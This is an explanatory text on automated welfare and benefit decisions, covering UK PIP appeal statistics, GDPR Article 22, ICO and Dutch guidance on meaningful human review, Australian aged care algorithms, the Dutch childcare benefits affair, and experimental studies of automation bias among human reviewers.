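Britain has unusually good figures on what tribunals learn from claimants. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024) reproduces an answer by the minister Mims Davies on why tribunals overturned PIP decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took the reasons from the tribunals' decision notices. The table gives the share of overturned decisions for selected years.

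| Recorded reason | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing oral evidence | 75% | 50% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
| Convincing new documents | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
| Other | 4% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

Over the whole period, tribunals overturned about 369,000 decisions. They recorded oral evidence as the reason in about 43 per cent of these cases and new documents in only about 6 per cent, which supports the case for hearing claimants in person.

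The figures also qualify DWP's old explanation that tribunals reached different results largely because they saw new evidence. That was true of most overturned decisions until 2018, if oral evidence counts as new, but it has been true of fewer than half since 2019. In most of the recent cases, the tribunal looked at much the same facts as the department and disagreed about them, so a better internal review might have changed the result without any new information.

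These reasons are hard to separate, however. The data contain only one reason per appeal, and a claimant who speaks convincingly may persuade a tribunal to read an old medical report differently. Davies warned that the figures were unpublished and might not give the full story. It is also unclear why the share attributed to oral evidence fell. It had already dropped from 75 to 43 per cent by 2018, so the pandemic cannot be the main cause.

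Claimants can give oral evidence before their case reaches a tribunal. The Justice Gap's *50,000 benefit decisions overturned without any new evidence* reports that 30,000 people won PIP appeals because of oral evidence that DWP could have obtained itself. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that staff began contacting claimants for further evidence during internal reviews in 2019. The share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. There was no comparison group, but the timing suggests that a telephone call at this stage can correct some decisions much sooner than an appeal would. By the quarter to April 2026, the share had fallen to 26 per cent.

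An earlier hearing would spare people a long wait. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals overturned 67 per cent of the Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decisions they heard from April to June 2026. Social security and child support cases took an average of 37 weeks to close.

### What selection into appeal does to the figures

Few PIP decisions reach a tribunal. DWP counted 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. By March 2026, claimants had appealed against 7 per cent of them. DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19 per cent of those appeals. Tribunals overturned 65 per cent of the decisions they heard, or 3 per cent of all initial decisions.

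The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in Eldridge's case. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent for refusals that people appealed after an internal review, but 3.3 per cent overall. The Court concluded that such statistics were relevant but could not settle whether the procedure was fair, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

In the British case, 65 per cent is probably much too high as an estimate of how often DWP is wrong, because people with weak cases are more likely to give up. But 3 per cent is probably too low, because some people with good cases give up too. They may be ill, or may think the internal review is final. To find the true rate, tribunals would have to hear a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

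The figures on oral evidence are also selective, because they cover only successful appeals and leave out people who spoke to a tribunal and lost. If tribunals overturn about 65 per cent of the decisions they hear and attribute 37 per cent of those results to oral evidence, then oral evidence is the recorded reason for success in roughly a quarter of hearings. Nobody knows how often it would help people who never appeal. PIP decisions also depend on how a disability affects the claimant's daily life, which the claimant is well placed to describe. Oral evidence may matter less in disputes about a date or a bank deposit.

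### When the citizen has to do the proving

An agency can describe a demand for evidence as a chance to be heard. HMRC's 73-question form gave families such a chance, but it also left them to do most of the investigation of a travel record they had never seen.

Some of this is unavoidable. People who claim PIP must return a form about their disability, and nobody else could fill it in as well. However, DWP automatically refuses those who miss the deadline. A missing form is poor evidence that somebody is not disabled, since illness can make a long form harder to complete. In July 2021 the share of internal reviews that changed an award jumped. DWP attributes the jump mainly to disputes over unreturned forms, after it had changed the time allowed for sending them back, so reviewers evidently overturned many of those refusals.

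The Australian agency that averaged people's annual income went further, in a scheme widely known as Robodebt. It asked people to explain differences between their tax records and the earnings they had reported, sometimes several years earlier. If they did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, it could use the average to calculate a debt. They had been invited to respond, but the agency had no evidence of what they had earned in any particular fortnight. In the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that the averaged figures could not establish that Deanna Amato owed the money.

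## What makes human involvement meaningful: legal tests and the power to change the result

An agency can invite a citizen to respond and still leave the decision to a computer. Data protection law in the EU and Britain restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. To meet this standard, a person must take a real part in the decision, not merely sign it off. Agencies have a strong interest in meeting it because the restrictions then do not apply. HMRC similarly said that its child benefit suspensions were not automated because a member of staff made each one.

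### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

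Benefit agencies usually need a law that authorises the automated decision, which gives claimants weaker protection than a contract or consent would. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, the article requires only that this law contain suitable measures to protect them. The GDPR's preamble says these measures should include human intervention, but a preamble is not binding by itself, so each parliament has some choice. Hungary, for example, gives people the right to have an official repeat the procedure, though this has little effect in practice.

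Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an official approves every result without thinking about it, Article 22 still applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other firms. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for details of her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks nearly always refused a loan if the applicant's score was too low. The EU court held that producing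 the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract.

Otherwise SCHUFA and the bank could each have sent her to the other. The bank could have said that an employee refused the loan, and it would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made. Rijo reports that in another credit case, in February 2025, the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied.

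Governments often have a similar arrangement, in which one body supplies a score or a match and another acts on it. If a welfare office suspended payments whenever a household's fraud score passed a threshold, an official's signature on the letter would probably not take the decision outside Article 22. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a match like the one in Elin Marsh's case, because the court was considering a probability about a person's behaviour, not a missing journey. The court did not explain what an official must do to avoid drawing strongly on a score. Obtaining new evidence from the household would surely help, but spending an hour rereading the entries that produced the score might not.

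In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and failing to inform drivers properly. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Because the authority found that these decisions were fully automated, the fine gives little guidance on how thorough a review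 must be.

### What European regulators expect of a reviewer

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025) is a consultation draft for organisations that design reviews and the assessors who carry them out. The authority says that assessors should be able to judge whether they need information beyond the algorithm's data. If they have no room for that judgement, the decision may still count as solely automated.

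The authority gives two examples of entries that a program might misread. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. An assessor could often spot the comma from the file alone. For the empty field, the authority suggests that the assessor may sometimes need to contact the person, which would mean checking the person's circumstances. It also describes how a civil servant with a background in social work might once have visited a family to discuss its finances, whereas the civil servant and the family now both have to use an online form. If a situation is too complex for the form, the authority recommends letting the assessor depart from it.

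The authority does not want assessors to investigate everybody. It warns that people may dislike requests for more information and that an investigation can itself have a serious effect on them. Assessors also have biases, which may be a reason to use an algorithm instead. The authority therefore suggests training assessors to recognise when an inquiry is worthwhile and what alternatives exist.

This is sensible, but it depends on the assessor noticing something unusual. An assessor can see that an address field is empty, but Marsh's file looked the same as that of Joan Petty, the invented mother who really had moved abroad, so the files would give an assessor no reason to ring one and not the other.

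The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective oversight as involvement with a real, positive effect on outcomes. The EDPS says it is not interpreting the law.

Under this definition, a record check can be meaningful for an agency with good records and nearly useless for one with bad records. An agency could find out whether its own checks are meaningful only by comparing a sample of its reviewed decisions with reliable evidence about the people concerned.

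The EDPS also warns that a system won't refer unusual cases to a person unless its designers build this in. It suggests, for example, that a welfare system should alert an official if income records conflict with what an applicant has declared. In South Africa, where a program refused Buhle Sibya, a rule like this would probably have referred the question of her burial money to an official. If officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

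### The British test

Britain loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. Agencies may now take significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as many decisions about disability benefits do. The regulator, quoted in the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition with exceptions.

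Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, is the parallel provision for law-enforcement bodies and has the same wording. Ministers may also make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful.

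The regulator at the time, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its interpretation as draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
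- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

Someone has to review every decision before the organisation applies it to the person concerned, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as review either, because designers finish their work before anyone makes a decision about a particular person.

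These criteria do not cover obtaining new evidence. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, although the example does not mention anyone asking the employee for an explanation. In a similar example from the Dutch authority, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, but the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The clocking-in data alone would not have shown this.

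It is also unclear whether the British rules cover simple programs. In the ICO's view, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If a shop has chosen which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, a human made the decision. An agency would have a poor argument if it claimed that the official who chose an eight-week limit on absences likewise decided Marsh's case, because the program compared her travel with her claim, and the ICO gives the refusal of a benefit as an example of a legal effect. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with the ICO's refusal to count system design as human involvement. Even so, a clearer statement about fixed rules in benefit systems would be useful.

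The draft has separate safeguards for people who challenge a solely automated decision after an organisation has made it. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this human intervention, to distinguish it from human involvement beforehand. The organisation must explain the decision, let the person comment on it and have a human review it if the person asks. It normally has one month to respond. The reviewer should consider any evidence the person supplies as well as the data the system used, so a South African-style ban on new evidence would conflict with the draft. But the reviewer does not have to look for evidence the person has not supplied.

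Under these provisions, a citizen can ask for a review that considers new evidence if the decision was solely automated. Oddly, citizens don't have this right if an official confirmed the decision from the same data, because the official's involvement takes the decision outside the provisions. They would have to use the agency's ordinary internal review or appeal procedure, which may be better or worse.

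Organisations do not always describe their own systems correctly. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO collected evidence from more than 30 employers about recruitment software. Inside Privacy reports that many called it decision support, although it was often in effect rejecting candidates without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the standard inconsistently. This evidence from employers is relevant to benefit agencies because they too have a reason to classify a decision as human.

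The March text still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, but on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A new body took over the regulator's functions on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The regulator is preparing a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

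### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a person overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. The Dutch authority notes that this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.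 Article 86 allows people harmed by a decision to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

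Many benefit systems will remain outside the Act even then. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that suspends a payment eight weeks after the recipient flies abroad would probably be excluded, but a fraud-scoring model trained on past cases would not. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to both.

### Whether a diligent record check is enough

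The table compares what each test requires. The ICO has two rows because its draft treats involvement before a decision differently from intervention afterwards.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Must the reviewer look beyond the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Power to change the decision | Ability to assess the decision | No set amount | All relevant data | Only to consider what the person supplies on a challenge |
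| Dutch Data Protection Authority | Room to go against the algorithm | Training, including on when to inquire | Timing and workload both matter | May need more than the algorithm used | Sometimes, including by contacting the person |
| EDPS | A real ability to intervene | Enough to question the output | Enough to act before the result takes effect | The system's reasons and confidence | Depends on whether this improves decisions |
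| ICO, before the decision | Discretion to alter it | Training in the system's logic and limits | Before the decision applies | Data and factors behind the decision | No |
| ICO, after a challenge | Discretion to alter it | Training in the system's outputs and limits | Response normally within a month | The same data and the person's evidence | Must consider new evidence but need not seek it |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override or reverse the output | Necessary competence and training | No set amount | Ability to interpret the output | No |

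Suppose a trained official with full power to prevent the suspension had reviewed Marsh's match before her payments stopped. Suppose the official had spent an hour in the passenger database, confirmed that the flight was Marsh's, searched for a return flight under other spellings of her name, found none and let the suspension go ahead. Marsh would still have lost money she was legally entitled to, but the official's involvement would have been meaningful under the ICO's draft. It would probably also have satisfied the EU guidelines, and the AI Act's oversight duties if the Act covered the program.

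The agency would find the Dutch tool harder to satisfy if the official could not contact Marsh or consider other information. If the official could have phoned her but saw no reason to, the agency might pass this test too. Under the EDPS's definition, the answer would depend on whether such reviews improved the agency's decisions overall, which Marsh's case alone could not show.

These tests reasonably do not require an inquiry into each person's life, because they apply to banks, employers and landlords as well as benefit agencies, and a general duty to investigate would often be expensive and intrusive. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and people can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Marsh might be able to have her children's ferry journey added, provided she knew that the passenger data had caused the problem. Administrative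 law may separately require the agency to hear her or to find out the facts. An agency should therefore not treat passing the data protection test as proof that its review can find the errors in its records.

### Different powers to change a result

All of these tests require authority, but officials may need different powers for different errors. To correct Marsh's case, an official needs the power to add the ferry journey and run the program again. If every entry is right but the system's result is still wrong, the official needs the power to override it. If a rule itself produces an unlawful or disproportionate result, someone must be able to interpret it differently or make an exception. The call handler who spoke to Marsh could do none of these things.

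Officials may also be reluctant to use the power they have. The EDPS points out that some people hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct, while others feel unqualified to challenge it. Its main example of missing authority, however, is an external advisory group set up by Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which could not change how Ofqual applied its grading algorithm. Ofqual used the algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

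### Australian assessors without an override

When older Australians apply for government-funded care at home, an assessor asks about their health and daily life and enters the answers in a national digital system, the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to Aged Care Insite, the tool combines 11 separately validated assessment instruments. One algorithm uses the answers to place the person in a funding class and another sets their priority for care. *Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national auditor (ANAO), describes the classification algorithm as rules-based.

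Assessors therefore collect evidence about people's circumstances directly, many by meeting the person at home and others by telephone. A reposted article, *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026), puts the share of telephone assessments at one in four.

Since a new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025, assessors have been unable to replace the algorithm's result, even if they think it clinically inappropriate. Aged Care Insite reports that the government explicitly removed this power against expert advice. Under the ICO's draft, a decision counts as automated if a person only enters the data and the system does the rest, so an assessor's visit would not be meaningful involvement. This would be true even of a two-hour home visit, although a manager who reviews clocking-in data at a desk would meet the test.

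Correcting the answers may not be enough. In an invented example, a woman has slightly poor eyesight and mild memory loss. Each may add little to her score, but together they make it unsafe for her to manage her own insulin. If the algorithm does not allow for that combination, her classification can be too low even if every answer is accurate. An assessor without an override can either accept the result or exaggerate her symptoms to get a better one. Exaggerating would help her but would make the records less reliable, and the department could no longer use them to learn where its algorithm goes wrong.

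The department responsible for aged care has described standardisation as a way to allocate limited support consistently and fairly. If assessors could raise classifications freely, people with a sympathetic assessor or a persuasive family might get more than others with the same needs. With a fixed budget, someone else might then wait longer.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight and accessible review. In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care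 Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced a result, and that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The royal commission had called for people to be able to challenge automated decisions and understand the reasons for them, for the government to publish the underlying rules and algorithms, and for an oversight body to audit such decisions.

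The department replied that it had carried out 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. The case for an override rests on the harm an uncorrectable error can do, because nobody has yet shown that errors are frequent.

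The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing decision-makers to substitute their own result if the original is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted this and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee also called in November for immediate legislation to allow overrides, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. Some of the delay has other causes, since about 113,150 people in October 2025 were waiting for an assessment, which comes before any score.

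The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, though the Ombudsman was unsure whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. How much the new route helps will depend on the meaning of "exceptional". If the algorithm often undervalues a common combination of problems, people with those problems may not qualify.

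Letting assessors override the algorithm's result if they gave written reasons would address much of the department's concern about consistency. The department could compare how often each assessor overrode results and see whether a few were much more generous than the rest. If many assessors changed the same kind of result, the problem would more likely be the algorithm. The ICO recommends this kind of monitoring for reviews that follow a challenge.

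### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian government removed a power that assessors wanted. Dutch officials and judges believed for years that the law gave them no power to reduce a family's debt.

Parents in the Netherlands received advance payments towards childcare and had to pay part of the bill themselves. If a parent could not later prove that she had paid her full share, the tax office, which administered the benefit, often treated her as entitled to nothing for the year and reclaimed the whole advance. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent. The parent receives €9,000 but pays only €800 of her €1,000 share. The tax office then reclaims the full €9,000 because she paid €200 too little.

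A record check would confirm that €200 was missing, while a circumstances check would establish that the child had been in childcare all year, that the parent had not intended any fraud, and that the family could not repay the money. These facts would not have changed the result, because the tax office thought the statute required it to reclaim the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that strict reading for years, so a parent could explain her situation fully to an official, a reviewer and a judge and still owe the whole amount.

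Requiring parents to pay a share of the cost had a legitimate purpose. Some childminding agencies had advertised free childcare and financed it by claiming the benefit without charging parents their share. The government was under strong public pressure to stop fraud. But the all-or-nothing approach treated a parent who had paid most of her share the same as one who had joined a scheme to pay nothing.

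The tax office's reviewers also lacked information. The office used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications officials would check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials did not learn why an application had scored high. They could ask parents for more documents, but could not tell which feature of the application had raised the score or whether that feature was a good reason for suspicion. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

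On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and held that the tax office could set the benefit in proportion to the childcare costs a parent had actually paid, and had to weigh the consequences for her before deciding how much to reclaim. In the invented case, the parent and the benefit together had covered €9,800 of the bill. She would be entitled to 90 per cent of that, or €8,820, and would repay €180.

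The court did this by reading the existing statute differently, so officials had been wrong to think its wording left them no choice, although they could hardly have been expected to ignore the country's highest administrative court. In a 2021 report on its own role, the Council of State acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. By then a parliamentary inquiry had called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government had resigned over it in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

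Training, time and a fuller file would not have been enough to help these parents. The Dutch data protection authority warns in its tool that focusing on the details of human intervention can hide a larger problem with the decision itself. An official who believes the law forbids a fair result can at least record the hardship and refer the case to someone with the power to reconsider the rule. In 2020 the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits statute, explicitly allowing the tax office to depart from the rules when they had seriously unfair effects.

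## Automation bias: whether reviewers defer to the system

An official who has the power to change a decision may still accept whatever the computer proposes. This is automation bias if the official ignored or never looked at available evidence that the computer was wrong. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) write in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that researchers first noticed the problem in airline cockpits. They quote a 1996 definition by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described people using automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

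Mosier and Skitka distinguished commission errors, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the computer did not alert them to it.

Suppose Elin Marsh's file contains a September letter from her children's school. An official who confirms the suspension without opening it makes a commission error. Now suppose Joan Petty, who really did move abroad, left by ferry, and the program checks only flights. If a letter to her old house comes back marked "gone away", an official who files it and keeps paying her because the program hasn't flagged her makes an omission error. An agency that reviews only the cases its system flags will never find errors like the one in Petty's case.

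In both examples, the official had access to evidence. If Marsh's file showed only that the return flight was missing, an official who confirmed the suspension would be uninformed but not biased.

### Other reasons for agreeing with a computer

Agreeing with a computer can be sensible. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and an official working alone is right in 80, she'll do best to follow it every time, unless she can tell which cases it got wrong. Automated support often improves decisions overall, as Kazim and Tomlinson acknowledge.

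However, people do not always adjust their trust well. In a 2003 experiment that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, participants at first trusted an automated aid, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. Explaining a system to reviewers may therefore make them rely on it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

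People are also more likely to defer when several tasks compete for their attention, or when checking the computer's answer is complicated. This can happen even if they do not trust the computer much. Some later research suggests that having too little to do increases deference too, because people stop concentrating.

An official may also think the computer is wrong but follow it for fear of blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed what judges did even when the algorithm's predictions about defendants stayed the same. The judges had probably learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright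 suggests that the recommendation reduced the judge's risk of blame for a mistake, because the judge could point to it if a released defendant caused trouble.

Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' pretrial misconduct changed little.

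The remedy depends on why officials defer to the system. Busy officials need fewer cases, and those who fear blame need protection when they reasonably override the system. A training course on automation bias will not help either group much.

### Dutch experiments on advice and stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the first experiments on automation bias in public administration in 2023. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, the three studies took place in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. Each participant played a school board member deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts, and saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the prediction and others that a human expert had.

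In the first two studies, people's likelihood of following the number did not differ significantly depending on whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a human expert, so these results do not show that people defer to computers in particular. The participants in the third study were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. That study ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal made the front pages, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials wary.

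The second study also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. One group saw only teachers with traditionally Dutch names. For the other group, the teacher with the lowest score had a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants were more likely to act on the low score if the teacher's name was Moroccan, whether they thought the score came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern, so the experiments do not establish that Dutch officials defer selectively.

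Studies that compare trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert can show whether people trust the algorithm more, but not whether they trust both too much. A teacher who loses her job because the board believed a wrong number is harmed equally whether an algorithm or a person calculated it. Many participants in these studies also had little experience of algorithms. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that officials who use a reliable system every day may defer to it more, as pilots do.

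*‘Just like I thought’* reports similar selectiveness in another Dutch experiment, this one with police officers. The officers followed a mock predictive policing system when its recommendations matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This selectiveness should help officers reject recommendations that seem wrong to them. But an official who already suspects that families who fly abroad are cheating will see a false match as confirmation.

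### Monitors who missed the worst errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people improve predictions by checking them. They recruited 292 people, mostly students, in Switzerland in 2021 and asked them to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles, each with a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were equally accurate. The researchers made 108 participants accept the predictions unchanged and let the other 184 adjust them.

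People who could adjust the predictions did so 63 per cent of the time, and made them slightly worse. Their final answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept the predictions. They adjusted 60 per cent of the worst quarter of predictions, compared with 64 per cent of the better ones. When they adjusted one of the worst, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the better ones.

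These participants changed the model's predictions as often as they changed another person's, though by slightly smaller amounts, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they had no way of knowing which predictions were worst, because they saw the same nine facts about each student that the model had used, such as family background and favourite subject, and received no feedback on their answers. Both the model and the participants therefore underestimated gifted students with unpromising profiles.

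The experiment is therefore a good test of a record check, and it supports the earlier argument that rechecking the same data cannot reveal an error that doesn't show in them. It is weaker evidence about an official who can telephone the student's teacher. The participants were also mostly students doing an unfamiliar task, and a difference of 0.6 percentiles is small.

Participants who could adjust the predictions gave less accurate answers than those who could not, but they rated their confidence higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. An agency should therefore be cautious about relying on its reviewers' reports that their checks are working.

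### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory program

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

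About a third of the participants worked alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not measurably change how closely people followed the advice. Without a program, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair program removed that preference, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

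However, the professionals mostly did not obey the program. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either program's advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, meaning that people reject advice that would have helped them. The professionals also overrode the fair program in favour of the kinds of applicants they already preferred.

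The two results are compatible. A program can shift many decisions slightly in the same direction, and the combined effect can be discriminatory even if nobody follows the program closely. A supervisor reviewing one professional's choices might see independent judgement, and would notice the bias only by comparing outcomes for men and women across hundreds of cases.

Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest another obstacle. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the program.

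HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people followed biased advice more closely. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled race. Their choices mirrored the bias in a simulated program's recommendations. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base a choice on and may have used the recommendation as a tie-breaker. Benefit officials are in much the same position when they see two files like Marsh's and Petty's.

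### Admissions officers and a random score

All these experiments used invented or simulated decisions, but Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran theirs during the 2022 admissions cycle of a selective American university. They built two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers saw.

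If the officers deferred to the score, they should have admitted more applicants when they happened to see the higher score. The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher in those cases, which could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point.

Only about 4 per cent of the applicants with differing scores got in, so a rise of one percentage point would increase their chances by about a quarter. The experiment rules out heavy deference but not a modest amount.

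It also does not show why the score mattered so little. The officers may have ignored it, or relied on it but treated a 6 and a 7 as the same. They were experienced, they could read recommendation letters and school reports that the models did not have, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. An official whose screen recommends suspending a payment is under more pressure to agree than these officers were.

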